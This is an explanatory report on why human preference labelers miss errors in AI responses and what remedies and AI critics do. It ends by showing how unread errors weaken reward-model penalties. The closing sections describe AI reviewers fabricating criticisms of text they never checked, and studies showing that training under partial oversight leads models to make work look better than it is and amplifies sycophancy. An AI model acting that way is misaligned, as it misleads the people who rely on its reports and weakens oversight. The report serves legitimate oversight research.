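Comparison with the correct copies can show how much a noticed error matters. Suppose that 70% of labelers choose the canal reply when the date is right and 55% choose it when the date is wrong. The error then lowers the reply's share by 15 percentage points. If labelers notice the error 42% of the time, and errors they don't notice have no effect on their choice, then the error changes the choice in about 36% of the cases where they notice it (15 divided by 42). In the other 64% of those cases, labelers either already preferred the other reply or judged the explanation of the locks more important than the date.

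## Ways to get labelers to look at more of a response

If a test with planted errors shows that labelers leave many of them unread, a project may want to get its labelers to read more. Researchers have tried several ways to get people to look at more of an image, and most have failed. Their controlled experiments did not involve preference labelers, so a project should test any of these methods on planted errors before adopting it.

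### Showing people where they have not looked

Drew and Williams tested whether feedback from an eye tracker helps people search images, since people remember poorly where they have looked. In six experiments, 109 people searched for a small, faint shape hidden in an image, usually a busy outdoor scene.

| Experiment | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Holding down a key showed a red tint over the areas they had not looked at or, in other blocks, over those they had | No more accurate, no faster |
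| 4 | A grey cover over the image faded wherever they looked | Much slower, no more accurate |
| 5 | After answering, they saw again only the ten areas (out of 24) that they had looked at least, and could change their answer | Found 80% of targets instead of 71%, with fewer false alarms |
| 6 | The same as in experiment 5, but half the images had a target instead of a quarter | No more accurate |

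In the five experiments where feedback showed no benefit, the data were about five or six times as likely if feedback made no difference as if it did. That is moderate evidence that the feedback doesn't work, not just a failure to detect an effect.

Drew and Williams think the gain in experiment 5 was probably a fluke. The target lay in one of the ten flagged areas on only about 8% of the trials that had a target, and people found it on 46% of those. Even if they had missed all of these targets at first, the feedback could have added only about 4 percentage points (0.08 × 0.46), but the observed gain was 9. Without feedback, people missed 29% of targets, so flagged areas probably held little more than a quarter of the misses (8/29). Most of the missed targets were in places people had already looked at for longer. Drew and Williams suggest the feedback might be more useful in a task where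 search errors are common.

*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports four similar experiments with 369 people. In the first, people looked for the cartoon character Waldo in crowded pictures, and a grey cover lifted wherever they looked. Their accuracy (hits minus false alarms) was 64%, compared with 50% for people without feedback. But greying out the areas people had already seen lowered accuracy from 57% to 43%, and uncovering the picture piece by piece on a timer lowered it from 49% to 32%. In the last experiment, a search for a letter, feedback made no difference.

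Greying out may have done harm by discouraging people from going back. They returned to an area 13% of the time, compared with 30% without feedback. A labeling site that marked paragraphs as "read" could have the same effect, which would be a problem when a labeler sees 1914 in one reply and needs to go back to the 1924 in the other.

This kind of feedback may still work better for long responses than for pictures, because labelers probably skip more of a long response. The site could use its scroll log to show a message such as "You have not opened the last two paragraphs", which is easier to act on than a red tint over a landscape. Nobody seems to have tested such a message on labelers.

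### Showing people where they looked longest

An older result from radiology seems to contradict these failures. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer* (Van De Luecht and Reed, 2021) reports that performance improved by 16% when readers looked at a chest X-ray again with feedback based on how long they had looked at each part of it. Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel published that experiment in 1990 and describe it in *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images* (1993). A computer circled the places where a radiologist's gaze had rested for more than a second. Compared with a second look without the circles, a second look with them raised correct reports by 20% and lowered false reports by 27%.

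The circles marked places the radiologists had already examined, while Drew and Williams marked places people had neglected. Radiologists looked at tumours they missed for an average of 2.44 seconds, but at areas without a tumour for only 0.51 seconds. A long look therefore suggested that a tumour was there, and the feedback gave radiologists another chance to correct a decision error.

The gaze data may not have been essential. When the same researchers circled likely tumour sites without using eye movements, performance rose by 21%. They suggest that a circle helps by separating a tumour from the confusing anatomy around it. But people became worse at detecting tumours outside the circles.

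Kok, Niehorster and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning*, compared both kinds of feedback. They taught 78 medical students to find lung nodules. After each of 16 practice X-rays, a third of the students saw which areas they had looked at for at least a tenth of a second, a third saw which areas they had looked at for at least a second, and the rest saw neither. On a later test without feedback, the groups diagnosed 65%, 60% and 69% of the X-rays correctly, so neither display seems to have helped.

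Showing the students everything they had looked at could correct very little, because they completely overlooked only two of the roughly 390 nodules in the test. Showing them where they had looked for a long time was more relevant to their mistakes, but only 4 of the 26 students who saw this display said they had used it to think about their decisions. Kok and colleagues measured what students had learned, not whether a second look improved the first answer, so their result does not refute the older one.

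Asking labelers to recheck the sentences they lingered on is less promising for text. It would lead them back to doubts they had not resolved, but readers often pass over an error at normal speed, so it would miss a wrong date they read without slowing down.

### When reading again helps

A second reading helps only if the labeler might notice something they missed the first time. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (*Errors in visual search*, 2024) studied how often this happens by having people look for a T among Ls and showing them every display twice. Suppose someone misses a share P1 of the targets the first time and P2 the second time. If the misses are random, the share missed both times should be P1 × P2. If the person always misses the same targets, it should be the smaller of P1 and P2.

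When the letters were easy to see, almost all the misses were random. When some letters were faint and the background was noisy, only some of the misses were random, and people were more likely to miss the faint letters both times.

Li and colleagues also give a formula for the share of targets that a person will always miss:

d = (P12 − P1 × P2) / (1 − P1 − P2 + P12)

Here P12 is the share missed both times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a labeler misses 40% of planted errors on each reading and 30% on both. Then d is 0.14/0.50, so the labeler will always miss 28% of the errors and has a one in six chance of missing each of the others on any reading. A second reading lowers the share still unnoticed from 40% to 30%, but a third lowers it only to a little over 28%. If all the misses were random, two readings would leave 16% and three about 6%.

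These figures probably overstate how much rereading helps, because people can't remember hundreds of displays of letters, while a labeler may well remember a response and skim it the second time.

### Adding a second labeler

A second labeler may read different passages and know different things, and helps more when the two miss different errors. In the earlier example with 200 planted errors, labelers never looked at 30% of the errors and noticed 60% of the rest, so each missed 58%. The table extends that example to several labelers.

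| Labelers | Missed by all, if their misses are independent | Missed by all, if they skip the same passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | 34% | 41% |
| 3 | 20% | 34% |
| 5 | 7% | 31% |

Suppose a labeler skips the passages that contain 30% of the errors and misses 40% of the errors in the rest. That labeler misses 58% of all errors (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40). Two independent labelers would both miss about 34% (0.58 × 0.58). Two who skip the same passages but are otherwise independent would both miss about 41% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.40), and adding more labelers who skip those passages can't bring the figure below 30%. If the labelers also lack the same knowledge, the extra ones may find nothing new.

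A project can also lose errors that only one labeler notices. If three labelers work independently, 80% of the errors are noticed by at least one of them, but only 38% by two or more. A majority vote on whether a response contains an error would therefore catch slightly fewer errors than a single labeler, who notices 42%. It is better to have somebody check every error that any labeler reports.

A second reader catches more but also raises more false alarms, as breast cancer screening shows. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms that two radiologists read separately. The first reader recalled 2,928 women for more tests and detected 616 cancers. The second recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. The extra reader increased the number of cancers found by 13% and recalls by 21%. Labelers would probably raise more false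 alarms than radiologists, given how often crowd workers mark correct text as wrong.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra targets to keep people alert did not improve sensitivity over double screening, so planting targets is not an obvious substitute.

### Giving labelers different orders

Two labelers are less likely to skip the same passages if they see them in different orders. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that labelers look at 90% of errors near the start and 50% of those near the end. If two labelers read in the same order, both skip 1% of the early errors and 25% of the late ones, an average of 13%. If one reads in reverse order, both skip only 5% of the errors (0.10 × 0.50), although neither reads more than before.

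A related test in breast screening changed the order of patients instead of passages. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) found that radiologists' recall rate was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* describes a trial in 44 English screening centres in which one reader went through each batch forwards and the other backwards, so that they would be at their best for different women. The completed trial, published in 2016, found no significant difference in cancer detection.

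One reason may be that attention did not decline much within a batch. According to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, real-world evidence of such declines is scarce and conflicting. One study of radar operators found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes, and another found none. The case for varying the order within a response is stronger, because labelers seem to neglect the end, and moving a file to the front helped code reviewers find one of two defects. But this method suits a list of separate tips or a set of code files better than an explanation of how canal locks work, which would make little sense out of order.

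### Changing what labelers have to do

A question about a late passage gives labelers a reason to read it. For the Panama Canal reply, a project could ask "What followed in 2016?", which directs labelers to the sentence with the wrong date without mentioning that date. The questions should cover random passages, or labelers will learn to read only the end. With four answer choices, someone who reads half of each response and guesses the rest would get about 63% right, so a couple of dozen questions should usually be enough to distinguish them from a careful reader. But a labeler can find the answer by scanning for "2016" without reading the text around it. Nobody appears to have tested whether this proposed method helps labelers catch errors.

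With a checklist, labelers give a separate answer about each kind of error, such as wrong dates, wrong figures and unsupported claims. In a laboratory experiment that Li and colleagues describe, people looked for both specific objects, like a particular hammer, and broad categories, like any animal, and they often missed the categories. Of three remedies, only a checklist that required a yes or no for every kind of target reduced those misses, and it made the search much slower. A labeler in a hurry could still answer "no" to every item without checking.

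Asking labelers to mark the faulty words before choosing a response goes further, because they have to find the error and show where it is. The marks are unreliable, though. In the sample of crowd workers' marks from *LLMs as Span Annotators*, only about 65% pointed to a real problem, even counting marks that were partly correct or gave the wrong type of error. The researchers judged 29% to be wrong and could not decide about the rest.

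Marking is also slow. Those workers took an average of 129 seconds per text of about 118 words, which they had to compare with source data. At that rate, two responses of the length in NVIDIA's project would take about ten minutes. Marking doesn't suit omissions. It may also change the preference, because a labeler who has just marked a wrong date may give it more weight than a user would. Labelers also need a "no error found" option, or they will mark something just to move on.

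Splitting a response into short segments is another way to stop labelers from skipping parts of it. Li and colleagues mention that military analysts used to divide aerial photographs into a grid and mark each square once they had examined it. This could prevent them from overlooking a region, but it took far longer. Labelers should control the pace and be able to go back, because people did so badly when a timer uncovered the picture for them. Splitting a response also makes it harder to spot contradictions between paragraphs.

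Highlighting the differences between two responses shortens the task. Islam and Song underlined the differences for the workers who checked their video answers. Workers could step through the underlined parts and had to explain each choice in at least 20 words. They nearly always chose the intended answer, but the study had no comparison group without highlights. It also pointed workers to the relevant moments in the videos, so the highlights may have contributed little to this result.

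The answers in that study were near-copies. Independent answers from two models would differ in almost every sentence, so the highlights would cover most of the page. If both answers said that the canal opened in 1924, the date would not be highlighted.

An alternative is to box every date, number and name. When Li and colleagues boxed every letter in their search displays, people searched more slowly but missed fewer targets, mainly because they made fewer fixed errors. A dot that jumped around the display and a square that moved across it in a spiral had no effect. Boxes might therefore help labelers who read past a plausible but wrong date. Unlike AI-made highlights of suspected errors, they don't suggest which details are wrong.

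### Why minimum times and coverage rules can backfire

The easiest remedy is to require labelers to spend a minimum time on each comparison or cover a minimum share of the words. Peltier and Becker describe an earlier experiment that gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too quickly. Participants took longer but were no more accurate, perhaps because they decided as fast as before and then waited.

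People who look at more may not find more. Van De Luecht and Reed report that training people to view X-rays in a systematic order made them look at more of each X-ray but did not improve detection. In *An investigation of feed-forward and feedback eye movement training*, people who watched replays of where they had looked during a virtual reality military exercise began to look around more like experts, but their measured performance did not improve.

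Labelers also have a reason to satisfy the rule without reading. They can leave the page open while doing something else, or scroll to the bottom and wait. With mouse-reveal reading, a labeler could cover every word of a 136-word response by dragging the cursor across it for 22 seconds, at 160 milliseconds a word. An honest reader might cover only about 60% of the words, as in the earlier cursor example, so a rule requiring 90% coverage would reject the honest reader and accept the labeler who just dragged the cursor.

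Reading records are more useful for choosing which work to review than as a condition of payment. Labelers should know that the site records their reading, but they don't need a numerical target. If a project enforces a reading rule, it can test the rule by planting errors near the end of some responses. If coverage rises but labelers don't notice more of these errors than before, they are probably scrolling without reading.

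If labelers spent one more minute reading for each judgment in a project like NVIDIA's, with about 40,000 comparisons and three to five labelers for each, the project would need 2,000 to 3,300 more hours of paid work. It makes sense to add that time only for the kinds of errors that extra reading can keep labelers from missing.

| Why the labeler let the error pass | Remedy to try | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
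| Never reached the passage | A message about unopened paragraphs, questions on random passages, or different orders for different labelers | Proposed for labelers; similar gaze feedback mostly failed in image searches |
| Had a lapse of attention | A second, independent labeler | Tested in breast screening, where it also added false alarms |
| Read the claim but did not question it | Boxes around every checkable detail, or a checklist | Tested in laboratory searches, not on text |
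| Read the claim but could not know it was wrong | A search engine, a source or a specialist | More reading will not help |
| Noticed the error and forgave it | A separate record of errors, or different ranking rules | More reading will not help |

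## When an AI points labelers to possible errors

Having labelers read more of each response takes time and may not help them notice errors. An AI critic, a language model that looks for mistakes in another model's response, could instead point them to the passages that most need checking. In the Panama Canal reply, it might highlight "August 1924" and add a note that the canal opened in 1914, with a link to a source.

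Correctly marking the date as a possible error could help labelers who would otherwise miss it for different reasons. A labeler who would have stopped early has a reason to read the last paragraph, and one who would have read past the date has a reason to doubt it. A labeler who didn't know when the canal opened can follow the link. But labelers may overlook errors that the critic leaves unmarked. If it highlights only the figure of 26 metres, a labeler may check that figure, find it correct and never reach the date.

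### The case for an AI critic

OpenAI researchers trained models to criticise summaries in 2022 and code in 2024, to help people evaluate AI output. Current models are much better at finding errors. In Litvak's test with 100 errors planted in psychology papers, the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 for about 30 cents a paper. All the systems together caught 93.

AI reviewers can also check material that human reviewers rarely open. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists compared AI and human reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Several commented that an AI reviewer had gone through the underlying code. One wrote that the AI had raised a possible problem nobody could have found from the manuscript alone.

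Such help can also improve people's judgments. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who review requests for default judgments, which are court rulings against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. With an AI assistant that cited passages in the case file, they judged more accurately whether each legal requirement was met and took 24% to 34% less time. They were also more precise, and there was no sign that they overlooked more.

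In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, and they worked faster when highlights linked an answer to the facts it relied on. The study also cites earlier research in which good highlights saved people time but poor ones made them less accurate.

### What marks do to radiologists' gaze

Radiologists have tested this idea the longest, using computer-aided detection (CAD) software that marks suspicious spots on a scan. American hospitals adopted CAD widely for mammograms. Pesapane notes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit.

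A 2012 eye-tracking experiment by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, described in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024), suggests one reason people miss unmarked targets. A red circle sometimes marked the target and sometimes something else. People were more likely to miss the target when the circle marked something else. They also looked at less of the display when it contained marks. Drew and Williams take this to mean that marks draw attention away from unmarked areas.

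Two recent studies recorded radiologists' eye movements with and without AI marks. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues) used a commercial AI system and mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) is a pilot study that used 180 chest X-rays and simulated AI marks. The table gives the change when marks were available.

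| | Mammograms (Gommers and colleagues) | Chest X-rays (Matsumoto and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 12 | 3 |
| Coverage | Fell from 11.1% to 9.5% | Rose by 10.5 percentage points |
| Time looking at the lesion | Rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds | Rose by 1.3 seconds |
| Time before first looking at it | No clear change | Fell by 1.3 seconds |
| Total reading time | No clear change | Rose by 4.9 seconds |

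In the mammogram study, radiologists were more accurate with AI, even though their coverage fell. Their accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They recalled women with cancer for more tests in 785 of 900 readings with AI, compared with 735 without it, although chance could explain this second difference. So lower coverage is not necessarily a bad sign. If the AI is usually right, radiologists may miss little by spending less time on the rest of the image.

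The two coverage results are less contradictory than they look, because Gommers and colleagues counted the area around each fixation, while Matsumoto and colleagues counted every part of the lung that the path of the gaze crossed. The X-ray figures also come only from the 96 lesions that the marks correctly identified. In that study, the session with marks came first, so the radiologists may have read faster and looked at less in the second session because they had got used to the task. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* reports an earlier study of colon scans, which also found that marks drew readers to growths sooner but made them take longer overall.

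### The radiologist who followed the marks most closely

The marks in the chest X-ray study were deliberately imperfect. Of the 120 X-rays with a lesion, 96 had a correct mark, 12 had no mark, and 12 had a mark in the wrong place. Another 60 X-rays had no lesion, and 12 of those had a false mark. The radiologists knew that the marks were supposed to be right about 80% of the time.

One radiologist, with five years of experience, gave the answer that the marks implied in 94.6% of cases, compared with 71.4% and 77.4% for the other two. The table shows how many X-rays this radiologist judged correctly. The third row is the published total minus the other lesion groups.

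| X-rays | Number | Correct with marks on display | Correct without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion, correctly marked | 96 | 95 | 79 |
| Lesion, no marks | 12 | 2 (16.7%) | 8 (66.7%) |
| Lesion, false mark elsewhere | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| All lesions | 120 | 97 (80.8%) | 95 (79.2%) |
| No lesion, no marks | 48 | 47 | 31 |
| No lesion, false mark | 12 | 2 | 7 |

The marks seem to have made almost no difference to how many lesions this radiologist found, 97 instead of 95. But the radiologist found 16 more of the marked lesions and 14 fewer of the unmarked ones, a change that a hospital would miss if it looked only at the total.

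The radiologist apparently treated X-rays without marks as normal. This reduced false alarms from 17 to 1 on the 48 that were normal, but led the radiologist to miss ten of the 12 unmarked lesions.

These numbers are small, and the other two radiologists did slightly better on the same 12 X-rays when the marks were shown (8 right instead of 7, and 7 instead of 5). The radiologist who followed the marks most closely changed from right to wrong on six of the 12 and never from wrong to right. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time. But this radiologist had the most extreme result of the three, so the result is weaker evidence than the 3% suggests.

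The order of the sessions is another weakness. Everyone read the X-rays with marks first and without them at least two weeks later, so practice could have improved the later results. Practice is not an obvious explanation, though, since the other two found fewer of these lesions in the second session.

Matsumoto and colleagues did not analyse gaze on the unmarked lesions in their main results, so it is unclear whether the radiologist failed to look at them or looked and dismissed them. The distinction matters for labelers because an error mark could discourage them from reading the rest of a response or from doubting what they read there.

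### Cancers that the AI missed

A larger study, which used a real AI system and reversed the order of the sessions, found a similar loss. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten experienced readers to judge 60 mammograms without AI, then again with it six weeks later. Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers typically detected 71% without AI and 39% with it. Any benefit from practice would have come in the AI session, so session order is unlikely to explain the losses in both studies.

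The readers also made slightly fewer fixations per second on the missed cancers, 0.44 instead of 0.47. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib and colleagues as attributing the undetected cancers to reduced search effort. That may be part of the explanation, but the rate fell by only about 6%, and we can't tell from it whether the readers looked at the cancer. Some may have looked at a faint cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

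False marks did less harm than missing ones. When the AI marked something on a healthy mammogram, readers correctly cleared the woman 39% of the time, compared with 21% without AI. Readers can examine a false mark and reject it, which they can't do when a mark is missing. But false marks still slowed readers down. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the typical reading took 25 seconds with no marks and 34 with four or more.

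The researchers chose cases so that the AI was wrong unusually often, and it missed 14 of 40 cancers. The study therefore measures what happens when the AI fails, but provides little evidence of how often it would fail in a clinic.

### More reliable marks make people stop sooner

Moher and colleagues tested whether the accuracy of the marks affects how people search. Their 163 participants looked for a T among Ls on a noisy background, and a third of the displays contained a T. Some participants never saw marks. Others saw a red circle on every display with a T and on half of the displays without one. When there was a T, the circle surrounded it 75% of the time for one group and 25% for another.

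| Circles | Found the T when it was circled | Found it when it was not | Found it overall | Time spent on circled displays with no T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63% | 63% | 4.4 seconds (no circles) |
| On the T 25% of the time | 84% | 62% | 67% | 4.5 seconds |
| On the T 75% of the time | 89% | 42% | 78% | 3.3 seconds |

Reliable circles helped overall, but people who had them were much worse at finding a T outside the circle. They also gave up more than a second earlier when there was no T to find. Moher and colleagues call this early quitting. They did not record eye movements, so the shorter times are indirect evidence that people looked at less of the display.

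Unreliable circles did no such harm, although people still used them to find targets faster. This suggests that quitting early is partly a choice. The experiment's design implies that when the circled letter was not a T, there was a 20% chance of a T elsewhere with the reliable circles and a 43% chance with the unreliable ones, so it made sense to search less with the reliable circles. But people may have searched too little, because checking the rest would have taken only a few seconds.

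If labelers behave similarly, a better critic will help them catch more errors in total but make them worse at catching the ones it doesn't mark. In the earlier example, labelers noticed 84 of 200 planted errors, or 42%. Suppose, with invented figures, that a critic marks 140 of the 200 and labelers report 90% of those, or 126. Without the critic, they would have noticed about 25 of the 60 unmarked errors. If that number falls by the same proportion as it did for the mammogram readers, they will notice only about 14. They would then find about 140 errors in total instead of 84, but about 46 of the 60 errors they missed would be ones the critic had missed too.

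The 46 may well be an underestimate, because errors that a critic misses are probably harder for people to notice too. This is also a reason to be careful about using a critic from the same family as the model that wrote the responses, since both could get the same facts wrong.

### Marks at once or after a first reading

The obvious way to keep labelers from missing unmarked errors is to hide the marks until they have read the response and given a first answer. Moher and colleagues did not test this, since they showed every circle from the start. They cite research by Kunar and colleagues, along with the 2012 eye-tracking experiment, as suggesting that wrong marks do more harm when shown from the start than when shown after a first decision.

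Gommers and colleagues' method falls between the two. A figure caption in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) indicates that radiologists looked at part of each mammogram before switching on the AI's marks. That could help explain why the AI did not get them to look at the cancer any sooner. In 2025 the team was running further studies to compare marks that appear immediately with marks that appear on request.

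In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts marked brief arousals in sleep recordings. The study gives some support for using AI as a later check, and it recommends AI help particularly as a quality-control step. Experts who used AI that way, with an explanation of its output, often counted arousals more accurately than the AI alone, though they usually weren't better at identifying individual ones. Using AI this way did not prevent over-reliance, and at least one expert accepted many of the AI's mistakes.

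Showing the AI's criticisms only after the labeler has read the whole response has drawbacks. The AI no longer saves much time, and labelers may read less carefully if they know that help is coming. *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues, 2019) calls this a possible "safety-net" effect. Labelers may also dislike the delay. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at a Swedish company mostly preferred AI reviews that appeared upfront to ones they had to ask for, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

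Instructions can also help a little. Moher and colleagues cite an experiment by Kunar and Watson in which telling people to ignore the marks reduced the misses and false alarms that wrong marks caused, but did not eliminate them. But a labeler who ignores the marks also loses their benefit.

For preference labeling, a reasonable design would be:

1. The labeler reads both responses, chooses one and reports any errors, without seeing the critic's marks.
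2. The site reveals the marks, and the labeler can change the choice or report more errors.
3. The site keeps both sets of answers, so that the team can see what the marks changed.
4. In some comparisons, the team plants an error and removes any mark on it.

The team can compare first answers in this design with those of labelers who never expect any marks. If the labelers who expect marks find fewer planted errors, the safety-net effect is probably real. To test marks that appear immediately, the team can show them to a random subset of labelers and compare how many unmarked errors each group finds. Scoring marked and unmarked errors together would hide the loss on unmarked ones, as it did for the radiologist.

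### Can an AI judge check everything itself?

A project could keep the AI's marks from affecting labelers by letting the AI judge responses alone. In the mammogram study, the AI alone did better than the radiologists who used it, as Jeremy Wolfe noted in an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. An AI judge also receives the entire response, so it can't stop halfway through as a labeler might, but it may not check every sentence.

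*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, an audit from August 2026, tested two AI reviewers on 145 errors planted in 55 conference papers. The reviewers detected 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check numbers, claims and figures.

The models were Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-124B, which were far from the strongest available at the time. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of planted errors when it reviewed a paper in one pass. The two tests used different papers and errors, so comparing their results shows only roughly how much the models differ.

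Even a strong model's ability to find errors depends on how it goes through the text. Nguyen and colleagues also used a system that splits a paper into passages, checks each against its neighbours and keeps a running summary of earlier passages. With this system, GPT-5.5 caught 71.6% of the errors, and the rate for a much smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rose from 14.7% to 33.0%. The improvement was especially large for faulty reasoning, which can depend on statements that are far apart. Most attempts to make people search more systematically have not produced such improvements.

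Combining different models also helps. Six models using the passage-by-passage system together caught 83.3%, whereas running the same model three times in Litvak's test found no additional errors. A second judge, like a second labeler, is most useful if it misses different errors from the first, and the August audit suggests that models do differ in what they miss. Working from text alone, Pixtral detected 36% of numbers that contradicted other parts of the paper, while Qwen detected only 1%.

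A longer list of criticisms isn't necessarily better. The GPT-5.5 version that caught 71 of Litvak's planted errors made 512 comments on ten papers. That is about 51 comments per paper, of which only about seven matched planted errors. Many of the others may have been right, since real papers have faults besides the planted ones, but Litvak did not measure false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues found that people who used their system complained most often about false alarms and trivial objections. A labeler who received that many comments on a response would soon learn to ignore them.

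An AI can also write a detailed criticism of text it hasn't checked. In the August audit, half of the reviews written without access to a paper's figures described those figures anyway. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro looked for planted errors in academic papers. It found 18 of 30 in small batches of papers but only 4 of 144 in large ones, where it reported invented errors such as a "telepathic squirrel". The model had to fetch the papers from links, so it may have failed to open some of them, and each test ran only once.

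Parekh and colleagues recommend that software check every reported error against the source text. A labeling site could require the critic to quote the exact words it objects to and discard any mark whose words do not appear in the response. This would remove the mark about the squirrel, but a labeler or another model would still have to check whether objections to real sentences are correct. The site would also need a different format for omissions, such as the seven that every system in Litvak's test missed, because an omission has no words to quote.

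## What unread errors do to reward models and to the oversight of long work

When a labeler misses an error, with or without an AI critic to help, their choice still goes into the training data. A short calculation roughly shows how much this weakens the reward model's penalty for errors. The problem is probably worse when a person must approve a long report or an AI agent's changes to a code base, because they rarely have time to read everything.

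### How unread errors weaken the penalty

Suppose that two replies about the Panama Canal are equally good, except that one gives the wrong year. A labeler looks at the year with probability q. If they look, they notice the error with probability d and choose the correct reply. Otherwise they guess. The correct reply therefore wins with probability

qd + (1 − qd)/2 = 1/2 + qd/2

Reward models commonly learn from such choices through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

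P(preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. With enough labels, the reward model learns the gap that matches how often the correct reply wins:

gap = ln((1 + qd) / (1 − qd))

The table uses d = 0.6, as in the invented test with 200 planted errors.

| Labelers who look at the error | Correct reply wins | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
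| 100% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 77% | 1.21 |
| 40% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 10% | 53% | 0.12 |

An error that 40% of labelers look at gets about 40% (0.49 / 1.21) of the penalty of an equally noticeable error that 90% look at.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an idealised formula for how training on these scores changes a model. Training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(β × score), where β is how hard the developers push towards high scores, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. If a model originally gave the wrong year half the time, training with β = 1 would reduce that to 23% of the time if 90% of labelers had looked at the year, and to 38% if only 40% had.

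If labelers overlooked every kind of error equally often, developers could make up for much of the loss by raising β. This doesn't work when labelers read some passages much more than others. A higher β strengthens every preference in the scores, including preferences for style, so errors in rarely read passages still count for too little relative to other preferences.

### When guesses follow length or fluency

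Labelers who notice no error may prefer whichever response is longer or sounds more confident, rather than guess at random. If they choose the correct response with probability g instead of 1/2, its overall probability of winning is qd + (1 − qd)g.

Suppose the reply with the wrong year is also longer, and g is 0.3. If 90% of labelers look at the year, the correct reply wins 68% of the time and the gap is 0.74. If only 40% look, it wins 47% of the time and the gap is −0.13, so the reward model gives the wrong reply a higher score. With these numbers, the wrong reply scores higher whenever fewer than about 48% of labelers look at the year.

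Harder training then makes the problem worse. With β = 5, a model that initially gave each reply half the time would give the wrong one 2% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second. Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. Training makes a bad behaviour more common if the responses that show it tend to get high scores.

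Some evidence suggests that length sways even expert evaluators. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had lawyers compare AI-written legal work of deliberately varied quality, in which the better answer was nearly always longer. For 300 of these comparisons, the researchers replaced the weaker answer with a new one that was longer than the better answer, and asked the same lawyers to judge again. The share who preferred the better answer fell from 70% to 44%. Only 12 lawyers took part, and length may not explain the whole drop, since a longer answer can contain more useful analysis. The experiment also didn't separate lawyers who missed a weakness from those who noticed and forgave it.

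*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) is a theoretical study of a related problem, in which evaluators see only part of what an AI does, so training favours whatever looks good to them. It proves that the AI will then make its work look better than it is, spend too much effort on making a good impression, or both. The theory doesn't fit exactly, because a labeler could scroll down and read the last paragraph. But if labelers predictably don't, a model has much less to gain from getting that paragraph right. Whether models trained this way make more errors near the end of their responses seems to be untested.

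### More labels do not restore the penalty

Suppose again that 40% of labelers look at the error and the rest guess at random. With 100 labels, a team would estimate that the correct reply wins 62% of the time, give or take about ten percentage points. With 10,000 labels, the margin would shrink to one point, but the estimate would stay at 62%, below the 77% the team would get if more labelers looked.

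Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same distinction for stress among labelers. If stress pushes their choices in random directions, the effects average out, but a shift in one direction remains however many labels a project collects. They offer this as a hypothesis and have no data on labelers. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) similarly concludes that when labels are used to check whether a model's stated confidence is accurate, larger samples, averages and majority votes do not generally remove the bias that labeling errors cause.

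*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that training followed much the same trend when noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels as it did with clean labels. This seems more encouraging, but the noise came from the Bradley–Terry model, which reverses close choices more often than clear ones. A reward model that assumes the same pattern can recover the original preferences. It cannot detect that labelers ignored an error because it was in the last paragraph.

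Majority votes raise the penalty for both errors without correcting the imbalance between them. If three labelers judge each pair independently and the majority decides, the penalty rises from 1.21 to 1.86 for the error that labelers read more often and from 0.49 to 0.74 for the one they read less often, which is still only about 40% as large. If guesses favour the longer reply, as in the example above, a majority vote lowers the correct reply's share from 47% to 45%.

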